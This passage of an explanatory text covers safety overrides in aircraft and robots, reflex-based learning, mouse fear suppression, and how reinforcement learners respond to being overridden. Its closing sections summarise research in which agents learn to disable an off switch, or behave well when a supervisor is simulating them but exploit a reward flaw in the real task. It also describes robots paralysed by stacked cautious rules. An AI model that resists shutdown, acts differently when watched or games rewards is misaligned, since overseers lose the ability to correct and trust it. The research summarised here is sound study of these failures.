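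### An override that pilots had to keep undoing

In Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. This contributed to the fatal crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes the Lion Air crash in detail.

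The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded to a high angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. A wing stalls if its angle of attack becomes too large. Boeing added MCAS mainly to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s and meet certification rules for control forces near a stall. The system worked like an emergency reflex, though it wasn't one in the usual sense. It had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and it moved a surface that the pilots also controlled.

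The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. On Flight 610, that sensor read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The pilots could turn the stabiliser back with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still read too high. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped a nose-down trim command, but Boeing designed MCAS to disable that function while it was operating.

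In a little over five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for only 10. The pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft still descended.

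A change during development had made each mistake harder to correct. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees for low speeds after flight tests. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it to that limit, compared with seven under the original design.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully correct each activation, so it considered repeated activations no worse than a single one. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault and landed safely, but they switched off the stabiliser's motor only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations. A skilled crew could therefore overcome the system if they recognised the problem in time or fully corrected every activation.

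Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions in the Ethiopian crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian authorities' finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a faulty sensor reading. US authorities objected that the report did not sufficiently consider the crew's performance, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022). Both can be right, because ordinary human errors will lead to crashes when an override needs a perfect correction every few seconds.

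The US aviation regulator, the FAA, took a similar view of the design. Before allowing the aircraft to fly again, it required that safety no longer depend on how quickly pilots responded to a stabiliser failure (FAA, 2020). Boeing changed three properties of MCAS that are relevant to any fixed override.

| Property | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One sensor | Both sensors, with protection against a false reading from one |
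| Repetition | Could activate again after each pilot correction | Activates once for each period of high angle of attack |
| Strength | Commands could add up beyond what the column could counter | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |

### What safety margins cost

An override can also slow a robot down when nothing goes wrong. For example, the office fetch robot has to limit its speed when it passes cabinets that could hide a person half a metre ahead. The table uses the earlier stopping-distance formula to show how this limit falls with each cautious assumption the designer adds.

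| Assumption added | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None (0.1-second delay, braking at 4 m/s², 0.5 m available) | 1.64 m/s |
| Wet floor, so braking at 2 m/s² | 1.23 m/s |
| Distance sensor wrong by up to 10 cm | 1.08 m/s |
| Delay of up to 0.2 seconds | 0.93 m/s |

Each assumption is reasonable, but together they reduce the speed by 43%. The robot keeps to this lower speed at every cabinet, even though a wet floor, a bad reading and a slow command will seldom coincide. A designer could recover some of the speed by measuring the floor's grip, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement.

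A fixed override can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In simulated tests of the CarryOn shield, adding the shield to the policy trained on safe demonstrations greatly reduced violations but hardly increased safe completions, so the share of episodes that ended safely with the task unfinished must have risen from about 22% to 68%. The shield mostly replaced collisions with unfinished tasks, which is worthwhile around people but not in an empty warehouse.

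Protection doesn't always reduce performance. UEREBot did slightly better with its barrier function than without it, because leaping into a wall stops the robot from reaching its goal. In the two-robot foraging task, however, collisions did no lasting damage, and robots with fixed behaviours scored well below those without them. These results fit a pattern in which a safety margin reduces performance least when the accidents it prevents would have ended the task.

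Several cautious rules can also combine to paralyse a robot. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes how this can happen when one component forbids slightly risky squares, another penalises detours and a third discourages energy use. Each time the robot plans, it then rates standing still slightly above any movement. The delay is itself dangerous if the robot is supposed to bring help to an injured person.

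### Avoidance that prevents its own correction

A robot that never enters a place cannot discover that the place has become safe. Suppose a robot chooses the route with the lowest score, counting one point per step plus a penalty for places where it has come to harm. The direct route to the kitchen takes 6 steps but crosses a square with a penalty of 10, so its score is 16. A detour takes 14 steps with no penalty, so the robot chooses the detour. Because it revises the penalty only when it enters the square, it will still take the detour years after someone has removed the hazard.

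Howard found this kind of avoidance in a simulated agent that searched a grid for food. Even when the agent could see the whole grid, learned fear penalties could dominate its choices and send it on long detours although safe routes existed. Howard calls this behaviour phobic. The agent learned this fear, unlike most of the machines described so far, which have fixed reflexes. A hard-wired prohibition would be even more persistent, since no experience could change it.

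A simpler rule, "always move to the least frightening neighbouring square", can trap an agent in a loop. In Howard's example, square A has a fear value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. From A, the agent moves to B, the square with a value of 0.3. B's other neighbours both have values of 0.4, so the agent returns to A and repeats the cycle forever. A small penalty for undoing the last move would break the loop, but Howard argues that such local repairs can leave the larger pattern of avoidance in place. Howard proposes using an evolutionary algorithm to generate difficult worlds that expose these failures before the robot goes into service.

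Anxiety and chronic pain may involve the same problem. Someone whose back has healed may keep avoiding bending, and so never have the painless experience that would weaken the fear. Mahajan and colleagues also linked both conditions to fear that fails to fade, and used a T-shaped maze to show how avoidance can hide a reward. Howard compares the looping agent to a socially anxious person who alternates between staying home and walking alone. These are analogies between patterns of behaviour. The simulations show that avoidance can sustain itself, but not how much of any patient's illness works this way.

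The learning rule also matters, because the fetch robot doesn't collide with anything after it backs away from a squeaking door. If it counts this as evidence that the door is safe, its prediction of danger will weaken even if a trolley still stands behind the door. If it ignores the result because it never went through, the prediction will persist even after the trolley has gone. The robot can find out whether the trolley is still there only by going to look.

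Whether the robot should check if the hazard is still there depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the kitchen example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the hazard remains. If it does, testing the direct route once is 2 units worse than taking the detour, which gives an expected loss of 1.8. If the hazard has gone, the robot saves 8 units on each trip, which gives an expected gain of 80 over 100 trips. The test is clearly worthwhile. But if the hazard were a fall that would destroy the robot, with a penalty of 10,000 instead of 10, the test would be worthwhile only if the chance that the hazard remained were below about 7%.

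A designer can sometimes choose a trigger that lets a robot test whether a blocked action is safe without switching off the reflex. The fetch robot's reflex fires half a second before contact, which is 50 centimetres from an obstacle at one metre per second but only 5 centimetres at a tenth of that speed. The robot can therefore creep through a narrow doorway and learn that it fits. A rule that stopped it within 50 centimetres of any obstacle would keep it out at any speed.

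### When the costs are worth paying

A rough comparison can use the earlier example of a million decisions with 100 real dangers, counting a needless stop as one unit of loss and an accident as 10,000. If the override causes 1,000 false alarms, slower driving adds 10,000 units, and routes that the robot never tries add 5,000, the total loss is 16,000 units, however good the learned policy is.

Suppose the override also misses 1% of the accidents the policy would have caused, and that in 2% of those it catches, it responds wrongly, as Cruise's taxi did when it pulled over, and makes the accident twice as bad.

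| Dangers the policy would mishandle alone | Loss without the override | Loss with the override |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 100,000 | 20,960 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 16,496 |

With these invented figures, the override is worth having if the policy would mishandle more than about 1.7 dangers in 100. If an accident cost ten times as much, that figure would fall to about 0.17. Most of the override's cost comes from slow driving, so narrowing the safety margins would help more than eliminating false alarms. Wrong responses matter little here because they are rare and only double the harm. They would matter far more if the override could cause accidents where there had been no danger, as MCAS did.

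The comparison is harder in practice because nobody knows the policy's failure rate for certain. Suppose it mishandles 0.1% of dangers on ordinary days but 60% on smoky days, and one day in 20 is smoky. Its average failure rate is then about 3.1%, and the expected loss is about 31,000 without the override and 17,500 with it. The override still isn't worth having on the other 19 days, so anyone who judged it by a week without smoke would want to remove it.

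The main argument for keeping an override rigid is that a policy able to cancel it would do so when it misclassified a dangerous path as clear. Letting the policy cancel the override whenever it classifies the path as clear would remove most false alarms on ordinary days, but it would also remove the protection against these errors. Even if cancellation removed all 16,000 units of other losses, the expected loss would return to about 31,000. In Tempe, Uber's software switched off Volvo's own emergency brake whenever the software was driving, so the brake could not act when the software misjudged the pedestrian.

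The argument depends on the override having better evidence than the controller it overrules, or at least evidence that fails at different times. On Flight 610 the override had worse evidence, because MCAS relied on one bad sensor while the pilots could see that the nose was dropping. People may also bypass an override that was designed to be fixed. The F-16's designers feared this, so they made avoiding nuisance recoveries a higher priority than preventing crashes.

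A designer can therefore make some parts of an override harder to cancel than others. A brief stop by the fetch robot usually does little harm even if it is a mistake, so the policy should not be able to prevent it. Holding the robot still for an hour, or moving it again after a collision, can do much more harm and should require a second source of evidence. Koopman's proposal for the taxi makes the same distinction, since the car would still have braked by itself but would have needed a person's approval to drive on.

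## How learning makes a reflex fall silent

A fixed override is less disruptive if it seldom fires, and experience can make it fire less often in two ways. A driver who has learned to anticipate danger and slow down before a blind bend rarely triggers the car's emergency brake. A mouse that has seen many harmless shadows may stop running from them because its brain suppresses the response, even though the shadows still reach its eyes. Counting how often the reflex fires is not enough to distinguish these two effects, but they protect the agent differently when a danger is real.

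### A reflex that teaches

The weakness of every reflex is that it acts only after a sensor has detected trouble. Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, give the example of a hot surface. The hand pulls back after the pain starts, but the surface's radiated heat can be felt earlier, and a person who has learned that this warmth precedes pain can stop before touching the surface. They built a robot that had to learn to anticipate collisions in the same way.

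The robot was 16 centimetres across and drove at about 0.45 metres per second. It had three contact switches and two infrared range finders that detected obstacles up to 15 centimetres away, which gave it about a third of a second's warning in a head-on approach. When a switch closed, a built-in reflex made the robot back off and turn. At first, the range finders did not affect the wheels.

A filter stretches each brief sensor signal into a longer wave, so that an early signal is still present when a later one arrives. The command to the wheels is

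v = ρ₀u₀ + ρ₁u₁ + ρ₂u₂ + ⋯

where u₀ is the filtered collision signal, the other u's are filtered range-finder signals, and each ρ is a weight. The weight ρ₀ is strong from the beginning, which is what makes the collision response a reflex. The other weights start at zero and change at the rate

dρ/dt = μ × u × dv/dt

where μ is a small learning rate. If a collision follows a range-finder signal, the command to the wheels changes sharply while that signal is still present. The signal's weight then shifts so that next time the signal alone pushes the wheels the way the reflex did. A signal that came after the collision would shift its weight the other way. The rule contains no reward or penalty.

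How much a weight changes depends on the warning time T. For two identical filters, the change is proportional to

sin(bT) × e^(−aT)

where a and b depend on the filter's frequency and damping. With a filter tuned to one cycle per second and the damping used in the simulations, learning is fastest when the warning comes 0.19 seconds ahead. At half a second, it is only 18% as fast. The robot met walls at many angles, so its warning time varied, and Porr and Wörgötter gave each range finder ten filters to cover warnings of roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds.

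The robot learned in an arena of 2.4 by 2 metres with three obstacles. In the trial described in detail, it collided often at first and had its last collision after 85 seconds. The robot usually ended up steering away from obstacles as it drove around, but sometimes it stopped in front of one or rocked back and forth. Both outcomes count as successful learning, because the reflex signals only what to avoid. A fetch robot that learned only from its reflex might therefore stand still in the corridor instead of fetching anything.

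### Why the learning stops

Once the robot avoids every collision, u₀ stays at zero. If a single range-finder signal is left, then v = ρ₁u₁, and the total change in its weight over one encounter is

μρ₁ ∫ u₁ (du₁/dt) dt = μρ₁ × (final u₁² − initial u₁²) / 2 = 0

because the signal starts and ends at zero. The weight therefore stays where it was, and so does the avoidance.

This is exact only for one signal and very slow learning. On the real robot, the left and right range finders kept changing each other's weights after the last collision, though the weights never ran out of control. Porr and Wörgötter also cite their companion paper, *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem*, for the result that if a disturbance to a learned weight makes the reflex fire again, the resulting learning pushes the weight back. The reflex therefore has to keep working even when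 it rarely fires.

Daryanavard and Porr (2022), in *Sign and relevance learning*, use the same arrangement with a deep neural network. An inner loop, the reflex, compares the robot's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference, E. An outer loop contains the network, which receives earlier information and uses E as its training signal. When the desired state is zero,

E = −Q(A + D) / (1 + QH)

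Here D is the disturbance, A is the learned action, H is the strength of the reflex, and Q describes how the environment turns a push into a sensed error, E. Suppose Q = 1, H = 4 and D = 1. Without a learned action, E is −0.2, so the reflex removes 80% of the disturbance. It can't remove the whole disturbance, because it acts only in response to an error. If the network supplies an action of −0.9, E shrinks to −0.02. With an action of −1, E is zero and the reflex has nothing left to correct.

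Their robot followed a printed line at 5 centimetres per second. Light sensors under its body triggered the steering reflex, and a camera showed the network the line ahead. In one trial with fast learning, the network learned to steer from the camera image after a single deviation, and the error stayed at zero for the rest of the trial. Line following suits this method unusually well because the sign of the error shows which way the robot should have steered.

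### Distributed adaptive control

Since the early 1990s, Paul Verschure has worked with robots that build learning on top of reflexes. His theory, distributed adaptive control, divides an agent's control into layers. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) describes three layers above the body.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reactive | Runs fixed reflexes that serve the body's needs, such as safety |
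| Adaptive | Learns which sights and sounds predict the events that trigger reflexes, and adjusts the size and timing of the response |
| Contextual | Remembers sequences of situations and actions that ended in reward or harm |

The adaptive layer links events up to about a second apart, so it can learn that a wall in view comes before a bump. The contextual layer covers longer periods, and uses its stored sequences when the outputs of the reactive and adaptive layers are too weak to determine an action. Control can therefore pass from reflex to memory when the reflex is quiet, the reverse of what happens when a predator approaches.

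Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control*, add that the reactive layer provides the values that the adaptive layer learns from, since it monitors variables such as energy and safety. They see the reflexes as a useful starting bias, because the robot's first experiences come from behaviour that already makes some sense.

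A robot that learns to avoid walls changes its own training data, since it turns away earlier and sees different things. Verschure and colleagues argue that the adaptive layer must learn from its prediction errors to counteract this feedback. Porr and Wörgötter object that Verschure's theory separates its layers too strictly. Their robot appeared to learn from punishment, which the theory places at the contextual level, but it did so with a reflex and a simple correlation rule.

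*Distributed Adaptive Control* (2020) applies the theory to a robotic recycling plant. A reflex stops the robot when a person comes close to its path, and the adaptive layer can adjust the safety distance that triggers the reflex. If the distance shrank from two metres to one, the robot would stop less often even if it drove exactly as before. Fewer stops would therefore be poor evidence that the robot had learned to anticipate people.

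### Millán's robot and unfamiliar situations

In *Rapid, safe, and incremental learning of navigation strategies*, Millán (1996) used reflexes as a default for situations the robot had not learned about. A later review, *Robot Navigation* (Millán, 2002), explains that the robot's network consists of local units, each responsible for a small range of sensor readings. When no existing unit applies to the current readings, the robot uses its reflexes and adds a new unit that links such readings to the reflex's action. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the action. Because each unit is local, learning about a doorway doesn't spoil what the robot knows about a corridor.

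Suppose the fetch robot encounters a glass partition for the first time. Its reflex makes it back up 20 centimetres, and it stores that action for similar readings. If turning left works better on later visits, the stored action gradually shifts towards turning left. The reflex then stops acting at glass partitions but still acts in situations unlike any stored in the network.

Millán reports that the real robot could operate from the start and learned to navigate offices of moderate complexity within minutes. It also learned to avoid collisions with obstacles that its sensors could not detect, which a purely reactive robot can't do. However, this kind of reflex does not override the network. If a unit wrongly classifies a staircase as a familiar corridor, the robot follows the unit, so its safety depends on how well the network recognises unfamiliar situations.

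Millán's review also describes an experiment by Sharkey (1998), who trained networks to imitate a hand-written controller that approached a target while avoiding obstacles. They performed better than the controller but inherited some of its limitations. Millán's units can avoid this problem because the reflex provides only their first guess.

### Why avoidance lasts when nothing bad happens

If the fetch robot counts each safe pass as evidence that a place is harmless, the earlier prediction rule lowers its expectation of a collision from 0.89 to 0.29 after five passes. The robot would then become careless, collide and have to learn again. Many animals don't behave like this. In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. The dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the experimenters switched the shock off.

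The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed in the 1940s that the dog first learns to fear the signal. Jumping ends the signal, and the relief rewards the jump. In terms of prediction errors, a dog that expects −0.5 and receives 0 has an error of +0.5, which strengthens the action it just took. But the signal no longer precedes a shock, so on this account the fear should fade and the avoidance should stop. Later experiments found that well-trained animals do become less afraid of the signal but keep avoiding the shock.

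Seligman and Johnston suggested in 1973 that the animal holds two expectations: no shock if it jumps, and a shock if it stays. Each jump confirms the first expectation but leaves the second untested, as with the robot that kept taking a detour to the kitchen. If they are right, avoidance should weaken when something prevents the animal from acting, because it then discovers that no harm comes. Experimenters have weakened avoidance this way, although some fear can remain.

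Porr and Wörgötter's rule explains the persistence more simply, since the weight doesn't change while the reflex is silent. But it makes the wrong prediction about blocked avoidance. Suppose their robot has learned to turn away from anything its range finder detects, and someone pushes it through a soft plastic curtain without closing a contact switch. The collision signal stays at zero, so the weight stays the same and the robot still avoids the curtain next time. Because the rule changes the weight only when the reflex fires, an agent needs some other mechanism to learn that a trigger is harmless when the expected harm doesn't arrive.

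### Mice that stop fleeing from a shadow

Mice with access to a shelter often keep fleeing from a dark, expanding shadow over many repetitions and several sessions, even though nothing attacks them. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) therefore put a barrier between the mice and their shelter. They showed the mice shadows of increasing contrast, 90 seconds apart, then removed the barrier and showed them six to ten shadows at full contrast. The mice now rarely fled.

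The researchers adapted this procedure from *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, by Lenzi and colleagues (2022), who found that the learned suppression could last for weeks. Mice that ignored the shadow still fled from a threatening sound in the same place, so they had not become fearless in general. The suppression also depended on a mouse's history of threat and escape, so the number of shadows it had seen could not alone explain the effect.

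Because of the barrier, the mice may have learned that running was useless rather than that the shadow was harmless, but this can't be the whole explanation, since they could see and reach the shelter again during the test. Mederos and colleagues also used a longer procedure in which the shelter was always open, and the mice eventually stopped fleeing there too.

To find which parts of the brain were responsible, the researchers used light to silence or activate particular cells at different times. They focused on higher visual areas, which lie beside the primary visual cortex and combine sight with context, and on the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN). The vLGN, a small region beneath the cortex, receives signals from the eye and can inhibit the superior colliculus, where the escape circuit begins.

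| What the researchers did | When | Effect on the mice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced higher visual areas | During learning | Kept fleeing afterwards | 0.003 |
| Silenced higher visual areas | After learning | Still did not flee | 0.222 |
| Silenced only their connections to the vLGN | During learning | Kept fleeing afterwards | 0.003 |
| Silenced only their connections to the superior colliculus | During learning | Learned normally | 0.856 |
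| Silenced the vLGN | After learning | Started fleeing again | 0.006 |
| Activated vLGN cells that receive input from higher visual areas | Before learning | Stopped fleeing | 0.004 |

Silencing the higher visual areas in untrained mice did not affect their escapes. Mice therefore need these areas to learn that the shadow is harmless, but not to flee from it or to suppress the escape once they have learned.

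The groups had only 6 to 11 mice each, but the effects were large and the researchers confirmed several by a second method. For example, a drug that silenced the higher visual areas also prevented learning in the longer procedure with an open shelter.

### Where the memory lies

Silencing the vLGN could have made the mice flee by lowering their threshold for escape, regardless of what they had learned. The researchers therefore killed specifically the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas before training the mice. This impaired learning (p = 0.039), while killing the cells that receive input from the primary visual cortex did not.

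In recordings from 520 vLGN cells that responded to the shadow, 29% of the cells responded more strongly after learning, 13% responded less strongly and the rest stayed the same. Most of the cells that the higher visual areas excited responded more strongly after learning, and their responses remained stronger when the researchers switched off that input. This is good evidence that the lasting change lies in or near the vLGN. The mice's own movement is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers measured the first 300 milliseconds after the shadow appeared and mice took 1.73 seconds on average to start fleeing.

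The cells responded more because other cells inhibited them less. Learning releases endocannabinoids, chemical messengers that travel back across a connection to the inhibitory cell and make it release less transmitter. In brain slices from trained mice, the vLGN cells received inhibitory signals less often (p = 0.002), but each signal was as strong as before. Mice did not learn normally when the researchers blocked endocannabinoid production in the vLGN or the receptors that endocannabinoids act on. A drug that activated those receptors had a long-lasting effect on untrained mice, stopping them from fleeing.

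These vLGN cells are inhibitory, so inhibiting them less makes them inhibit the escape circuit more. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a shadow gives the escape circuit an input of 12 and the mouse flees if more than 8 remains after inhibition.

| State | vLGN cell's excitation minus inhibition | Input left for escape | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 10 − 8 = 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 | Flees |
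| After learning | 10 − 3 = 7 | 12 − 7 = 5 | Stays |
| After learning, vLGN silenced | 0 | 12 | Flees |

Mederos and colleagues expect changes in the superior colliculus, periaqueductal grey and other regions to contribute alongside the vLGN. They tested only one kind of threat. In The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* (2025), the neuroscientist Stefanos Stagkourakis, who was not involved, suggests trying other threats and other senses. Sonja Hofer, who led the study, says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism that helps overcome fear* (2025) that people have this pathway too, but the team has not yet studied it in humans.

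### Whether the reflex returns

Porr and Wörgötter's robot kept its collision reflex almost unchanged. In their simulations, the reflex's weight changed by more than 1% only after about 50,000 learning steps, while the robot needed no more than 20 pairings to learn. If a range finder had failed, the robot would have hit the wall and backed off, as it did before learning.

The reflex may not survive learning, however. In one case Porr and Wörgötter consider, a reflex and a warning signal start with equal weights, and the reflex weakens from the beginning while the warning signal gains control. They suggest letting a reflex disappear if the robot hasn't used it for a long time, but fixing its weight if it protects against life-threatening situations. Disuse is a poor reason to remove an emergency response, because successful anticipation makes every reflex look unnecessary. Disuse can also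 hide a fault. If the fetch robot always slows down in time, nobody will notice a broken bumper switch without testing it.

The escape circuit also stayed intact in the mice. They fled as soon as the researchers used light to silence the vLGN, and stopped when the light went off. This resembles a humanoid's tracking policy cancelling a reflex, except that the mouse's brain blocks the response before it starts. If the block remains when a real hawk arrives, the intact circuit does little to protect the mouse.

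Mederos and colleagues did not test what happens when the shadow becomes dangerous after an animal has learned to ignore it. They compare the suppression of escape to the extinction of a learned fear, in which an animal stops fearing a tone that no longer precedes a shock. An extinguished fear often returns after a delay, in a new place or after an unexpected shock. The suppression may be harder to reverse, since it can last for weeks. Mederos and colleagues think the two kinds of learning probably use different circuits.

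If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, then under the earlier rule an animal should flee whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. Suppose a mouse starts with a belief equivalent to having met one real hawk in 100 shadows. After n more harmless shadows, its estimate of the danger is 1/(100 + n), so it would need 900 of them to reach 0.1% and justify ignoring the shadow. At one every 90 seconds, that would take 22.5 hours. A mouse that stops fleeing sooner is either giving more weight to what it loses by fleeing or treating this shadow in this box as a special case.

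Silencing a reflex only in a special case is safer than silencing it everywhere. Lenzi and colleagues' mice still fled from sounds, which makes sense if much of the suppression happens in a visual region, before sights and sounds converge on the escape cells of the periaqueductal grey. A fetch robot could learn to ignore its range sensor at one plastic curtain while its bumper continued to work everywhere. If a person stood behind the curtain, the robot would brake only on contact. A robot that had instead learned to approach the curtain slowly could still brake in response to either sensor.

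Designers can also decide which reflexes learning may suppress. Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, simulated pairs of robots that had to choose between a large and a small reward and got nothing if both chose the same one. Each robot had reflexes that drew it towards the rewards and a collision-avoidance reflex that turned it away from its partner. The learned layer could switch off the attraction to either reward, but it had no connection that could switch off collision avoidance.

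## How learning algorithms respond to being overridden

Porr and Wörgötter's robot learned directly from its reflex, because each collision changed the weights on its range finders. Most learned controllers learn from reward instead. When a reflex overrides the policy, the reward comes from the reflex's action rather than the one the policy proposed, so what the agent learns depends on which action the algorithm credits.

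### Crediting "go" or crediting "slow"

Suppose the fetch robot comes to a blind corner. Going round it at full speed ("go") causes a crash and earns −10, driving slowly earns 8, and taking a detour earns 5. A shield blocks unsafe proposals, so whenever the policy proposes "go", the robot drives slowly instead and earns 8.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record an override. The table applies them to a robot that has so far proposed only "go" and "detour".

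| What the algorithm records | Value of "go" | Value of "slow" | Value of "detour" | Next choice | Result if the shield is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" earned 8 | 8 | Unknown | 5 | Go | −10 |
| "Slow" earned 8 | Unknown | 8 | 5 | Slow | 8 |
| "Go" earned 8 minus a penalty of 4 | 4 | Unknown | 5 | Detour | 5 |
| "Go" earned 4 and "slow" earned 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | Slow | 8 |

Crediting "go" with 8 makes the robot dependent on the shield. The estimate is accurate while the shield works, so more practice doesn't correct it. Even if the shield failed once in 20 times, "go" would be worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1, which is still more than the detour earns. If the robot proposed "slow" itself, it would also earn 8, so it would not learn to prefer the safe proposal.

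Crediting the outcome to "slow" teaches the robot about the safe action but nothing about "go". This can be a problem if the robot starts with high estimates for untried actions, which designers sometimes use to encourage exploration. If the estimate for "go" starts at 10, it stays at 10 because the robot never carries out "go". The robot keeps proposing "go" and crashes when somebody removes the shield.

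The penalty teaches the robot to avoid triggering the shield, but the detour earns 3 points less than driving slowly. The robot would discover this only by proposing "slow" itself, which earns 8 with no penalty. The penalty also has to be large enough, since a penalty of 2 would leave "go" at 6, still ahead of the detour. If the shield often raised false alarms, the penalty would teach the robot to avoid harmless places.

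### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without changing what it eventually learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and each time a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Trips therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though its designers care more about the boxes outside.

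"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy instead of an event in the world. The agent then records the forced action as its own, like the robot that credits "slow".

The learning rule also matters. Q-learning updates the value of stepping outside using the best value available afterwards. A related method called Sarsa instead updates it towards

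r + γ × (value of the next action the robot actually takes)

With γ set to 1, Q-learning uses the value of carrying a box, which is 1, even when somebody has just shut the robot down. Sarsa averages over what happened and gets 0.5. Q-learning therefore sends the robot outside, while Sarsa keeps it sorting indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" removes this difference by drawing the next action in the formula from the agent's own policy, even if the robot was forced to take a different one.

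Their proof for these two methods assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that never stops trying every action in every state. An override that always works would prevent this exploration, so the agent must sometimes ignore it. In one of their schedules, the probability of obeying an interruption after t steps is 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c would lower that percentage but slow the exploration. At the blind corner, the robot would have to crash to learn that "go" earns −10, so the theorem is a poor fit for a shield that has to prevent every crash.

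Indifference to interruption does not make a robot cautious. The warehouse robot, for example, keeps going out in the rain, and someone has to fetch it each time. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, since a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand. They also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

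### Which learning rules adapt to altered actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any difference between the action a policy chooses and the one the agent carries out, including differences caused by safety constraints or damage. They compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tests whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. For the next action in its update formula, "virtual" Sarsa uses one drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the one the agent carried out.

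Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best if nothing altered the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not the one affecting its current choice, and in some environments it has no stable solution. An algorithm that simply maximises total reward adapts to overrides by looking for the policy that yields the most reward with them in place.

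Langlois and Everitt then trained the four algorithms in small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most later moves random. The table shows where the trained agents were most likely to head.

| Algorithm | Towards disabling the off switch | Towards the whisky |
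|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Agents that ignored the off switch also ignored how whisky impaired their control over their actions. An algorithm that ignores every change to its actions can't distinguish a supervisor's correction from a broken motor.

A designer can change how Q-learning responds to overrides by choosing which action it receives. If it receives the proposed action instead of the executed one, it treats the random moves as a property of the world and learns to avoid the bottle. Likewise, Q-learning is indifferent to a shield only when it receives the executed action. In the go, slow and detour example, it becomes dependent on the shield if it credits the outcome to "go", the proposed action.

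In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping them. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced agents that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents are preferable despite their lower scores, because their failed attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

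The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every action in every state and never stop trying each one. A robot with a neural network does neither, so the theorems indicate the likely direction of its learning but don't guarantee it. The grid-world experiments show that ordinary reward-seeking can produce these responses, but not how often it does so in larger systems.

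### Different proposals, same safe action

When a filter corrects continuous commands, better and worse proposals can earn the same reward. Suppose the best speed at a corner is 0.8 metres per second, and the filter caps the speed at 1. The robot drives at 1 and earns the same reward whether the policy proposes 2 or 3 metres per second. A policy that proposes 3 therefore earns no more by trying 2.9, and may never learn to propose 0.8.

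Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". They compared treating the filter as part of the environment during training with treating it as the last step of the policy. The best achievable result is the same in both cases, but a learner may not reach it. In one quadrotor simulation, the policy settled on proposing an unsafe action, and the filter's correction was not the best safe action. Aliasing harmed learning more overall when the filter was part of the policy, although suitable remedies could close or reverse the gap.

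A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − safe action)²

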